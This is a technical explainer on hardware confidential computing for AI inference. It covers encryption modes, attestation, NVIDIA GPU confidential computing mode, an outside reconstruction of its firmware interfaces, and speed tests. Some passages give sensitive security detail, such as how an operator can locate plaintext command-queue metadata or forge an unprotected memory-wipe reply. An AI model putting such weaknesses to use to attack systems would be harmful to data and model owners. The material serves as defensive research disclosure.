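# Hardware Support for Securing AI Inference, and the Trust It Places in the Chip

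## What the chip does for AI security and what its users assume

Processors and AI accelerators (the chips, mostly graphics processing units or GPUs, that do the arithmetic for large models) now include circuits that encrypt data, isolate a running program from whoever operates the machine, and sign statements about which software is running. The industry calls the combined use of these features confidential computing. It appeals to customers because they no longer have to trust the operator's word on who can see what. They rely instead on the chip maker and on several facts about the chip, its firmware (the low-level software that comes with it) and the room that houses it.

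A hospital might want a language model to summarise a patient's record but own no machine big enough to run the model, so it sends the record over the internet to a rented server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes three parties in such an arrangement: the owner of the data (here, the hospital), the owner of the model (the company that trained it) and the operator of the machine (usually a cloud company).

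The hospital fears that the operator's staff, or an intruder who has taken over the operator's systems, will read the record. Ordinarily, they could do so easily. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, point out that the request, the reply and the model are all unencrypted in memory and on the wiring between chips while the model runs. Both the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers) can read them. The hospital also has reason to worry about the model's owner, whose program has to read the record and might keep a copy.

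The model's owner fears theft of the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model and represent most of the money spent on training it. The thief could be the operator, or the customer if the model runs on the customer's own premises. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* also includes among these concerns the operator's fear that a customer's program may contain malicious code and try to break out into the rest of the machine.

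Encryption in the chip addresses only some of these fears. It protects against an operator who reads memory, but not against a program that the model's owner wrote to log patient records, because that program runs inside the protected area. To guard against that, the hospital needs to know which program is running and what it does.

### Why data in use needs the processor's help

Engineers distinguish data at rest (on a disk), data in transit (on a network) and data in use (in memory, while a program works on it). Data at rest and in transit is routinely encrypted. Data in use is harder to protect because a model multiplies its weights by numbers derived from the data, and ordinary multiplication needs those numbers unencrypted. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data without being able to read it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for inference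 at the scale and speed that large models need. The data therefore has to be readable somewhere during inference, and its confidentiality depends on who can access it there.

Software alone cannot protect data in memory from the machine's operator, because the operating system controls the memory of every program it runs, a hypervisor controls the operating system, and the operator controls both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a software module that isolates one process from the others, which anyone able to load a second module at the same level can switch off. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the industry's own association, the Confidential Computing Consortium, concludes that the protection belongs in the lowest layer, the silicon. Users then no longer have to trust system administrators, driver vendors or the cloud company, but they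 still have to trust the chip maker and depend more on its work than before.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor in which hardware shields code and data from the machine's operator and its other software. Early TEEs protected a single process. Intel's SGX is the best-known example, and *OTRO* (2026) notes that the overhead of moving data in and out limited the size of its protected regions. A confidential virtual machine runs entirely inside a TEE, including its operating system, and can use terabytes of memory. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Models run mostly on GPUs, so NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential computing mode (CC mode) that extends the protection to the GPU.

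### What protection means

Confidentiality means that only permitted parties can read the data, and integrity means that nobody can alter data or a computation unnoticed. Under the Consortium's definition, a TEE must provide some level of assurance of data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity.

Freshness, a narrower property that is easy to overlook, means that every read of memory returns the latest version written. Suppose a program writes "consent given" at some address and an hour later overwrites it with "consent withdrawn". Without freshness, someone who had copied the older contents in encrypted form could put them back. The chip would decrypt them normally because it had encrypted them itself, and the program would read the outdated value. The Confidential Computing Consortium acknowledges that replay and rollback attacks are a grey area that some makers commit to defending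 against and others do not cover.

Inference integrity means that an output was computed correctly from the stated model, weights, input and settings. An operator could violate it without reading the record, by running a smaller and cheaper model than the one the hospital pays for. The Consortium reasons that if code and data are both intact, the result of the computation can be trusted too. This is true only if the check covers all the code and data that determine the result. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the protected program is a general-purpose loader that can serve many models, so checking the program alone does not establish which weights it loaded.

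### AES and its two modes

Nearly all the encryption in these systems uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). AES is a block cipher, which uses a secret key to turn a 16-byte block into another 16-byte block, and the same key to turn it back. It works in 10 to 14 rounds, depending on the length of the key, and each round substitutes bytes, rearranges them and mixes in part of the key material. A patient's record is much longer than 16 bytes, so encrypting it also requires a rule, called a mode, for applying the cipher repeatedly. The simplest mode encrypts each block separately in the same way, so it reveals which blocks of the text are identical.

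AES-XTS deals with this by mixing in the block's position. For a plain block P, number j within storage unit i, the encrypted block is

C = E₁(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T, where T = E₂(i) · αʲ

Here E₁ and E₂ are AES under two secret keys, ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit (exclusive or), and multiplication by αʲ is a fast step that makes T different for each block. In memory encryption the address serves as the position, so the same text looks different at two addresses. But the same data at the same address under the same key always gives the same encrypted block, so an observer can notice when a value comes back without knowing what it is.

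AES-XTS also does not detect tampering. If someone alters an encrypted block, decryption produces 16 bytes of nonsense without reporting an error. NIST (2010), the US standards institute, approved the mode for confidentiality on storage devices and stated that it does not authenticate the data. It is meant for devices where, NIST has since said, there is no practical way to expand the data to fit authentication tags. *XTS mode revisited* (Brož and Sedláček, 2025) lists BitLocker, VeraCrypt and self-encrypting drives among its users. Main memory is similarly short of room, and makers of server processors adopted this mode or close variants of it. But an attacker tapping the memory wiring could record every write, whereas a stolen disk gives only one snapshot.

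AES-GCM works differently. It uses AES to generate a stream of unpredictable bits and combines the text with that stream:

Cⱼ = Pⱼ ⊕ E(N, j)

N is a starting value that must be new for every message under a given key, and j counts the blocks. Because N changes, the same text encrypts differently each time. If N repeats, an eavesdropper can combine the two encrypted messages to get the exclusive or of the two plain ones, and can often work out both from that. The sender also computes a tag, a short check value that depends on the key and on every encrypted block. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ.

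This requires extra space for N and the tag, and some bookkeeping. A tag alone does not show that a message is fresh, since an old message still matches its old tag. To detect a replay, the receiver has to keep count of what should come next. The two ends of a cable can do this easily, but keeping a count for every block of a large memory takes a lot of storage. Asad and Grunseid describe the use of AES-GCM on the link between CPU and GPU.

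Dedicated hardware makes AES faster and more secure. The usual fast software method replaces each round with 16 look-ups in precomputed tables, so one 16-byte block takes about 160 look-ups even with the shortest key. Intel's AES-NI adds six processor instructions, four for encryption and decryption and two for preparing the key. OSDev Wiki's *Intel Advanced Encryption Standard New Instructions* lists single instructions that perform a whole round. Mid-range chips have had AES-NI since about 2010 (Intel) and 2011 (AMD). The time a table look-up takes can depend on secret data, so an attacker who measures it precisely may learn something about that data. The AES-NI instructions use no tables and, by Intel's account, take the same time whatever the data.

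An engine in the memory controller encrypts data without the program running any encryption instructions. It is a fixed circuit that encrypts data going from the processor to memory and decrypts it on the way back, which is how RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes memory encryption in TEEs.

### Hashes, signatures and the root of trust

Encryption hides the record from the operator, but the hospital still can't tell whether it has reached a real TEE running the right program. The chip needs two more tools to make that check possible.

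A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from an input of any length. The common SHA-384 algorithm produces a 48-byte hash. Changing one letter of the input changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. In this field, a measurement is the hash of some firmware, software or configuration.

With a public-key signature, the holder of a private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. Signatures can also form a chain. A chip maker can sign the public key of each chip it sells, and a customer who knows only the maker's public key can then check statements signed by any of those chips. Each chip holds a secret device key, placed in it at manufacture, which it uses to derive or certify its attestation keys.

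*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes how measurements build up when a machine starts. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader and then runs it. The bootloader measures the operating system kernel and runs that, and the kernel can do the same for an application. Each stage has to record the next stage's measurement before handing over control, because malicious code could otherwise report a false measurement of itself. Nothing measures the code that runs first. All later checks depend on this root of trust, which is usually fixed code and a secret key in the chip, and the only reason to trust it is that the manufacturer vouches for it.

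### A generic attestation exchange

Attestation is a signed statement by the hardware of what it is and what software it started, which a remote party checks. The Consortium's paper gives a six-step outline. With the hospital as the party that checks, and with one addition from Pattern Labs and Anthropic (the public key in step 3), it runs like this:

1. The hospital's software opens a connection to the server.
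2. It sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The program in the TEE passes the challenge to the trusted component of the chip and asks for a report. It also hands over a public key that it has just made, and keeps the private half inside the TEE.
4. The trusted component collects the measurements, adds the challenge and the public key, and signs the whole.
5. The server returns the signed report.
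6. The hospital checks the signature back to the chip maker, compares the measurements with values it has decided to accept, and looks for its own challenge, which rules out a recording of an earlier report.

The hospital can now encrypt the record with the public key from the report, and only the program in that TEE can decrypt it. The model's owner does a similar exchange before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, recommends cryptographically tying decryption to attestation in this way, but says that mature software for doing so is scarce. It also warns that confidential computing is not enough on its own to secure a whole system.

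In the NIST draft *Hardware-Enabled Security*, Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026) built a small working example. They put an encrypted model that predicts diabetes risk (a small statistical model, not a language model) into a TDX virtual machine on Microsoft's cloud. The machine obtained a signed report from its processor, an Intel service checked the report and issued a token, and a key broker accepted the token and released the decryption key. The model then classified one sample patient as high risk, and the program cleared the decrypted model from memory.

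For their demonstration, Bartock and colleagues describe a key release policy that requires up-to-date firmware and hardware security on the server, but the policy file they print sets the field that would enforce this to false. As printed, the policy would release the key to a machine with old firmware. Attestation provides an accurate list of what is running, but somebody still has to write the rule for what is acceptable.

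Another limit is that a measurement identifies a program without revealing what it does. To rule out a hidden log of patient records, the hospital, or someone it trusts, has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the measured program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest making builds reproducible, so that each party can compile the source itself and compare results.

Measurements often date from when the software started, and a report cannot show a break-in that happens after it is signed. Many customers will also leave step 6 to a checking service run by the chip maker or the cloud company. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a draft from a US non-profit research organisation, lists the compromise or coercion of such a service as a threat, and treats the service as something the customer trusts once the customer accepts its verdicts.

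### How a language model serves a request

A few terms help explain where protection slows inference and which data needs it. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the prefill phase, it processes the whole request, here the patient's record, at once. In the decode phase, it produces the answer one token at a time. To avoid reprocessing the entire text for each new token, it keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in GPU memory. These stored results are called the KV cache ("key-value"; the keys are unrelated to encryption). Because the KV cache is derived from the patient's record, it needs the same protection.

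The CPU directs all this by launching kernels, which are small GPU programs, unrelated to an operating system's kernel. A test program that Asad and Grunseid wrote to imitate a 36-layer model makes about 181 launches per decode step. In CC mode, each launch crosses an encrypted command channel, so the overhead of protection depends on both how often the CPU sends commands to the GPU and how much data passes between them.

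### The assumptions

A threat model defines which attackers and attacks a protection is meant to withstand. Attacks outside it may still be feasible, but the designers don't promise to stop them. None of the published threat models covers keeping the service running, since the operator can always shut it down. They disagree on physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium includes simpler ones, such as reading data out of chilled memory chips, monitoring the wiring and plugging in hostile devices. It excludes long or invasive work on the chip itself and attacks in the factory. MITRE leaves all physical attacks to the cloud provider's own security, which is slightly odd because the same document lists a malicious insider at the cloud provider as the first adversary.

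MITRE also assumes outright that the silicon works as specified, that the signing keys are safe and that nobody can break AES-256 or forge the hardware's signatures. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cover much of the same ground as risks that users of the technology inherit. Put together with the matter of freshness, the hospital and the model's owner are relying on seven things:

1. The design is correct: the isolation and encryption, as specified, leave the operator no way to read or alter protected data, including indirect ways such as measuring time or power use.
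2. The firmware is correct and sets protection up fully: it contains no exploitable error, and it switches on every safeguard that the attestation report implies.
3. The device key is secret: no one has obtained a copy, whether in the factory or from the finished chip.
4. Memory returns what was last written: no one can slip altered or outdated contents past the processor.
5. Nobody hostile has physical access: those who can open the server, touch its wiring or swap its parts do not use the opportunity to attack it.
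6. The manufactured chip matches its design: no one added, removed or changed circuits between the drawing and the finished part.
7. The cryptographic algorithms hold: no one can break the ciphers, hashes and signatures themselves in any practical amount of time.

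## How GPU confidential computing works: makers' documents and outside reconstruction

The first assumption on that list, a correct design, is hard to check for a GPU because NVIDIA has published only part of its design. Its documents name the main components and outline what they do. Much of the remaining detail comes from researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, who reconstructed it from the outside.

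### Graviton and HIX

Academic designs came first. Normally the GPU's driver, a program on the host machine, decides which application may use which part of GPU memory, so an operator who controls the driver can read everything. In *Graviton*, Volos, Vaswani and Bruno (2018) proposed moving that control into the GPU's command processor, the unit that receives work from the CPU. *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022) describes the mechanism. A small trusted monitor in the GPU labels each page of memory with its owner and handles every allocation. Range checks on the PCIe connection (the standard link between a CPU and its devices) keep the host out of protected regions. The application opens a command channel that the driver cannot access, obtains a measurement, and agrees on an encryption key with the GPU.

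*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) presents HIX, which leaves the GPU unmodified. HIX moves the sensitive functions of the driver into an SGX enclave on the CPU and changes the interconnect between CPU and GPU. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024), a survey of such designs, points out that HIX leaves data readable in GPU memory. Graviton does too, assuming that nobody can access memory inside the GPU's package.

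Outsiders could not build Graviton or HIX on a commercial machine. Graviton does not change the GPU's cores or memory controller, but it needs a new command processor, which only the manufacturer can add to a closed chip. Volos and colleagues therefore emulated the missing hardware on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs. HIX needed new CPU instructions as well as the altered interconnect. *SAGE* (2022) tried to avoid any hardware changes. A trusted program on the CPU has the GPU compute a checksum and times the response, because tampering should slow the computation.

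### NVIDIA's own account

NVIDIA could change its own chips, and its engineers adapted a feature its GPUs already had for protecting films. Decoded films were held in a protected memory region, and only secured display hardware could send them out of the chip. The first version for computing, in the Ampere-generation A100, was partial and kept data confidential but not code. Microsoft, which tested it in its cloud, describes a region of GPU memory that only authenticated and encrypted traffic may enter or leave. The H100, from the following Hopper generation, was the first GPU with full support. NVIDIA lists an on-chip root of trust and measured boot among Hopper's additions.

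According to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), GPU confidential computing requires a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, and the host cannot read the GPU's protected memory, so data passes through a bounce buffer, a shared area of main memory that anyone on the host can inspect. To send a patient's record, for example, the virtual machine encrypts it with AES-GCM under a 256-bit key and places the result in the buffer. The GPU fetches it, checks its authentication tag and decrypts it into protected memory. Both ends count messages, and the receiver uses its own count as the initialization vector, so a recorded message fails the tag check if someone sends it again.

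CC mode also disables the debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. It limits the server's remote-management controller to basic health information about the GPU. NVIDIA's threat model covers software attacks, replay, and "basic" physical attacks such as interposers on the PCIe link or on main memory. It excludes denial of service and "sophisticated" physical attacks.

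NVIDIA's documents conflict on at least one point, the replacement of encryption keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software automatically replaces a key before its starting values run out. But release notes from the same month (NVIDIA, 2025) list key replacement as unsupported on Blackwell GPUs and in Hopper's multi-GPU mode. In the Hopper mode, a customer who wants new keys has to shut down the virtual machine and start another. A white paper may describe an intention, so the release notes are a better place to check whether a feature is supported.

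### How the reconstruction worked

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied an H100 attached to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server. NVIDIA publishes the source code of the part of its driver that runs inside the operating system, so they added logging to it to follow each exchange with the GPU. CUDA, the software layer through which applications use the GPU, is closed-source, so they replaced OpenSSL, the encryption library it calls, with a modified copy that recorded every encryption and decryption. They compared the results with NVIDIA's patents, which are more detailed than its white papers but written in broad legal language.

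Gu and colleagues observed all of this from the CPU's side. The GPU's firmware is closed, so they inferred what it does from the messages that go in and come out. Their account of the chip is therefore less certain than their account of the driver.

### Secure boot

Three small processors inside the GPU start in sequence: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), then the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources, and then a security processor called SEC2. Gu and colleagues base this order on a post by an NVIDIA engineer on the company's forum. On some boards, a separate security chip made by Microchip starts before all three.

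1. Read-only code in the FSP checks the FSP's firmware and starts it. Where the Microchip part is present, it checks the same firmware as well.
2. The driver, inside the confidential virtual machine, puts two pieces of GSP firmware into unprotected main memory: a small loader and the much larger resource manager. It sends the FSP the loader's address, hashes and signature.
3. The FSP copies the loader into the GPU, verifies NVIDIA's signature and lets it run.
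4. The loader copies the resource manager into GPU memory, verifies it too, and starts it on the GSP.
5. The GSP starts SEC2. This happens wholly inside the chip, and Gu and colleagues could not observe it.

An operator can swap the firmware files while they are in main memory, but the signature check should then fail. A valid signature shows only that NVIDIA issued the firmware, which may still contain errors.

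In a 2023 talk, NVIDIA's engineers said that the FSP switches on CC mode and produces attestations, but the patents describe SEC2 doing both. Gu and colleagues conclude that this difference doesn't affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted area. That is fair for a hospital, which has to trust all the firmware anyway, but the difference matters more to someone trying to work out which firmware error would expose the device key. The reconstruction isn't quite consistent on this point, because it gives SEC2 sole access to the device key but ties the key's certificate to the GSP's read-only boot code.

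### Key exchange and the 44 keys

The driver and the GSP next agree on a secret using a standard protocol, SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). In the underlying Diffie-Hellman exchange, each side computes a value from a private random number, sends it, and combines the value it receives with its own number. Both arrive at the same secret, which an eavesdropper who sees only the two transmitted values cannot compute. The driver and the GPU derive 44 working keys from this master secret.

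| Part of the GPU | Traffic that the keys protect | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) | 6 |
| SEC2 | Data and signed commands from applications (2) and from the driver (2), commands to wipe memory (2) | 6 |
| Copy engines | Bulk data, for eight engines in two directions, with separate keys for applications and the driver | 32 |

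Copy engines move most of the data between protected GPU memory and unprotected memory. They encrypt whatever leaves protected memory, and check and decrypt whatever comes in. The GPU's computing cores cannot do this, so once a core has accessed protected memory, any attempt to access memory outside it causes a fault. This prevents a buggy program from writing the patient's record to the bounce buffer in plaintext.

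Several channels can share one copy engine and its keys, but each channel has its own message counters. With AES-GCM, sharing a key is safe only if no two channels ever use the same starting value with it.

All six SEC2 keys protect traffic going into that processor. SEC2 can decrypt data and verify signatures but cannot encrypt, so it cannot send protected replies. Gu and colleagues could find no reason for this.

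### The register firewall

Without CC mode, the host controls a GPU by reading and writing registers, small storage locations that hold its settings and status. The host reaches them through a 16-megabyte window of addresses called BAR0. In CC mode, a circuit that NVIDIA calls the BAR0 decoupler closes most of this window but leaves open the parts the operator needs to manage the machine.

NVIDIA does not publish a list of which fields stay accessible in CC mode, so Gu and colleagues wrote a program to read the whole window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with CC mode off and then on. With CC mode off, 7.94% of the fields returned a value and 80.25% returned an error code. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and 0.19% returned an error. The remaining 1,042 fields, about 0.02%, still returned non-zero values. Their purpose is unknown, and Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain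 it.

The scan is good evidence that the firewall exists and covers nearly everything. However, a zero may mean either that a register is blocked or that nothing exists at that address. The scan also only read registers, so it doesn't show what the host can still write. The small percentage means little by itself, because one control register that should have been blocked would be more worrying than 1,042 harmless temperature readings.

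### Five certificates and 64 measurements

Before sending anything secret, the software in the confidential virtual machine checks that the GPU is genuine and runs the expected firmware. NVIDIA states that software, firmware and the host never have access to the GPU's device key. At start-up, the GPU combines a secret stored in its fuses with measurements of its firmware to produce a separate attestation key, which it uses to sign its attestation reports. Changed firmware should therefore produce a different attestation key.

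A chain of five certificates connects that key to NVIDIA. The company's root certificate is at the top, followed by certificates for the GPU model, the provisioning authority, the individual device and the attestation key. The GPU supplies the last two, and the driver supplies the others. Because someone may have tampered with the driver, the checking software discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy. It verifies the signatures and checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificates.

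It then requests the attestation report, which has 64 measurement records. Each record contains the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also lists the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The checking software uses those version numbers to download signed lists of correct values from another NVIDIA service, then compares them with the records. If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready, and the driver begins to accept work.

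According to the release notes, a GPU that starts in developer mode, which unlocks the performance counters, is an exception and is marked as ready from the start. Attestation detects this mode and fails, so the danger is to customers who skip attestation.

NVIDIA makes the chip, certifies its key, signs its firmware, publishes the correct measurements and decides which certificates are still good. The hospital is therefore checking NVIDIA's statements against other statements by NVIDIA. This protects the hospital well against the operator, but much less against error or dishonesty at NVIDIA. The procedure also shows that a genuine GPU answered, but not that it is the one attached to the hospital's virtual machine. Later sections cover attacks that borrow or relay attestations.

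### What crosses between CPU and GPU

Gu and colleagues found six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, each with its own mechanism. Much of the software predates CC mode, and NVIDIA added protection to it piece by piece.

The driver and the GSP exchange commands and replies through queues in shared memory. To interpret these messages, Gu and colleagues took the codes of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit. They then dumped the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile operator could. The contents of the commands were encrypted, but the sequence numbers, the read and write positions, and a table of every queue element's address were in plaintext. The table is easy to find because its first entry is its own address, so an operator can scan memory for a page that starts with that page's address.

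An operator can use this metadata to see when the driver issues commands and sometimes to identify their type. An operator might also make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands by changing the read and write positions. Gu and colleagues observed the exposed fields directly, but they inferred from the layout that this manipulation might be possible and do not report testing it.

The driver also moves small amounts of data to and from the GSP. Gu and colleagues timed all 4,394 of these transfers between the start and end of a virtual machine's run. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes were clearly slower. An operator who times the transfers can therefore distinguish large ones from small ones, but only roughly.

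Memory faults leak even less information. The GSP encrypts each fault report, and the host sees only a pointer that moves when a new report arrives. Gu and colleagues rate the risk as low because faults are rare.

A fourth mechanism, unified virtual memory, moves pages of data between CPU and GPU as programs need them. The driver first uses a SEC2 channel to set up 16 pairs of protected channels. The SEC2 channel's queue pointers are in shared memory and are neither signed nor encrypted, so an attacker might point SEC2 at a different list of commands. But the commands are signed, so SEC2 should reject forged ones. The 16 pairs are better protected because their queues are in protected GPU memory and their commands are encrypted in transit.

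When a program frees GPU memory, SEC2 wipes it before anyone else can use it. The driver signs the wiping commands but does not encrypt them, so an operator can watch the wiping but cannot alter the commands. SEC2 cannot encrypt, so its reply that the wipe is finished is unprotected, and an operator could forge it. In principle, the driver might then treat memory as clean while it still holds part of a patient's record.

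CUDA's own traffic matters most to the hospital and the model's owner because it includes the record and the weights. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA's closed driver collect keys for SEC2 and the copy engines and call encryption functions, but they could not see which data it encrypts with which key. They offer what they call a reasoned speculation about how CUDA should protect the data, and in their table of findings they mark both the confidentiality and the integrity of this route as unknown. NVIDIA very likely encrypts bulk data here, given the keys, the library calls and the company's own description, but the outside check of this is incomplete.

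The metadata is not encrypted, contrary to Nertney and Mandakolathur's statement that any request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be. None of the exposed fields contains a prompt or a weight, and Gu and colleagues did not recover any user data. They recommend encrypting the command que
metadata and the exposed SEC2 fields, and either making command handling take constant time or adding random delays. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team before publication, but the paper does not mention a reply.

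### Is GPU memory encrypted?

Descriptions of the H100 differ on whether the data in its memory is encrypted or only blocked from outside access. In a customer story on NVIDIA's product page, model weights and audio stay "encrypted throughout active inference". Even the white paper mentions keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories". Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory while the GPU works on them. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), a study from the confidential-cloud company Phala, states explicitly that this memory is protected by a firewall and is not encrypted.

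They are right about the H100, whose memory NVIDIA leaves unencrypted and considers safe from common physical tools such as interposers. The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips sealed into the same package as the processor. Unencrypted memory is consistent with the white paper's account of the data flow, in which the GPU decrypts and authenticates data as it enters protected memory and then processes it. The looser phrases are probably shorthand for the encrypted link.

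According to the release notes, at least one newer product, the Blackwell-based RTX PRO 6000, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its memory chips, which are outside the GPU's package. The notes contain no such statement about Hopper or the B200, which use HBM inside the package. NVIDIA seems to encrypt memory traffic where someone could reach the wires and otherwise rely on the packaging for protection. The notes do not specify the cipher mode on the RTX PRO 6000 or whether it detects altered or outdated memory contents.

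The evidence about HBM on Blackwell is slightly weaker. Yin and Wang worked with a B300, but they cite Gu and colleagues for the firewall, who examined only an H100. In Yin and Wang's speed tests, work inside the GPU ran at nearly full speed. This is consistent with HBM being unencrypted but doesn't prove it, since a fast enough encryption circuit would barely affect the results.

A working firewall protects against an operator at a keyboard as well as encryption does, because the GPU blocks the operator's requests. But a firewall only controls requests that arrive through the chip's connections, so it can't stop a probe that touches the wires between the processor and the memory stacks. Someone who managed to attach such a probe to an H100 could read weights and patient records directly, whereas they would still need the key if the memory were encrypted. The protection against this attack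 is the difficulty of opening the package. Gu and colleagues describe dense wiring under protective layers and a high chance of destroying the chip. This is a real obstacle, but how hard it is to overcome depends on the attacker's budget and equipment, whereas no attacker can break a 256-bit key. The threat model leaves out an attack that might matter to a company guarding weights against a well-funded state.

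### Blackwell and Rubin

Large models often need several GPUs. These exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, through switch chips called NVSwitches. Hopper does not encrypt this traffic. Its multi-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs and all four switches in a server, so no other customer shares the links. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attack could compromise the NVLink data. The answer was that it could, but that equipment for reading the proprietary protocol may be hard to obtain.

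Blackwell adds encryption circuits to NVLink itself. According to an answer in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, these circuits work at close to the full speed of the link. The feature arrived some time after the announcement. The August 2025 white paper describes multi-GPU virtual machines with encrypted NVLink, but that month's release notes list support for only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine. A customer on the forum later reported eight-GPU B200 systems running with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590.

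Blackwell also lets several customers share one server's switches. Yin and Wang tested this on a B300 machine with eight GPUs. The operator can divide the GPUs into partitions of one, two, four or eight. A virtual machine with two GPUs moved data between them at 510 gigabytes per second. Two such virtual machines ran at once on separate partitions, and each detected only its own pair of GPUs. A four-GPU partition started correctly, but Yin and Wang ran no computation on it, and a fault in the operator's switch software kept them from testing an eight-GPU partition.

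That software, the Fabric Manager, runs on the host and programs the switches. A customer can verify the virtual machine, each GPU and its CC mode, and can see whether the links report a healthy status. Yin and Wang found that the customer cannot verify which Fabric Manager is running, how the operator has configured it, or what routing tables it has loaded into the switches. On these points the customer must trust the operator, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. If the link encryption works as described, misrouted traffic should still be unreadable where it arrives, so the gap is probably smaller than it sounds. But Yin and Wang operated the system themselves, so they observed isolation only under an honest operator.

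Hopper did better in one respect, because in Protected PCIe mode NVIDIA includes the switches in attestation along with the GPUs. Yin and Wang suggest closing the Blackwell gap by running the Fabric Manager in its own attested virtual machine and signing the routing tables.

Another planned change would eliminate the bounce buffer. Under a standard called TDISP, a confidential virtual machine that has verified a device can let it read private memory directly, while the PCIe link hardware encrypts the data. This would remove much of the overhead described in the next section and much of the exposed metadata. Both the processor and the GPU must support TDISP. Gu and colleagues note that under driver version 590 both Hopper and Blackwell still used bounce buffers, and that the first supporting code entered Linux in February 2026.

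Public material on Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is mostly promotional. NVIDIA calls it the first trusted execution environment to span a whole rack. The product page describes one security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and a "bare-metal" option. With that option, the model's owner runs a dedicated machine without a virtual machine and keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. NVIDIA promises on the page to protect "GPU execution, memory, and register states" but does not explain how. It is unclear whether Rubin encrypts its on-package memory or whether a customer's attestation covers the switches.

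### The limits of studying closed firmware from outside

NVIDIA does not release the source code for its GPU firmware, so outsiders cannot check the firmware for hidden behaviour by reading the source and reproducing the build, as they could with an attested program whose source is public. A matching measurement shows that the GPU runs the firmware NVIDIA listed, but only NVIDIA and anyone it has allowed to inspect that firmware know what it does with the keys it holds.

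Outside reconstruction gives the strongest evidence when it reveals a fault. Anyone with an H100 and the same driver can dump the shared memory and see the plaintext headers, whatever NVIDIA claims in its documents. "No issue observed" is much weaker evidence. It means that the messages looked right from the CPU's side during ordinary use, but firmware with an exploitable error, or with a deliberate back door triggered by a particular input, could produce the same messages. Such observations are also weak evidence for claims about the inside of the chip, such as SEC2's sole access to the device key. Testing those claims requires attacking the firmware, formally verifying it or examining the silicon.

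The results also go out of date as drivers change. Gu and colleagues tested one GPU model with one VBIOS version and two driver versions, 550 and 570. Earlier drivers signed the memory-wiping commands with a general-purpose key. Newer drivers have two keys reserved for these commands, one for signing and one for encryption, though at the time of the study the driver did not yet use the encryption key.

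## Speed tests: what hardware encryption costs inference

NVIDIA's firmware is closed, but anyone who rents a suitable GPU can measure how fast it runs. Several groups did so on Blackwell GPUs in 2026 and found that hardware encryption reduced throughput by anywhere from under 1% to more than half. Most of the variation comes from how often the serving software (the program that queues requests and drives the GPU) transfers data between the CPU and GPU. By comparison, homomorphic encryption can slow a computation up to 10,000-fold, according to Chrapek, Copik and colleagues' *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

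### How the tests work and who ran them

The basic method is to run the same job twice on one machine, with CC mode on and then off. Asad and Grunseid kept the disks, model files and GPUs the same and changed only the GPU's CC setting and the type of virtual machine, so the difference they measured includes the overhead of TDX on the CPU. Chrapek and colleagues instead rented separate confidential and ordinary H100 machines from Microsoft's cloud, so some of the difference they found could come from the machines themselves.

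Most of the Blackwell figures come from companies that sell confidential computing. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala. Verma and Drean wrote *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026) for Tinfoil, which runs all its models inside TEEs. These companies have a reason to want low figures, though Phala and Tinfoil both published losses well above 10%. Phala presents its results more favorably in its marketing than in its research. Its blog post about the paper that reports losses of 13–27% is titled *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026).

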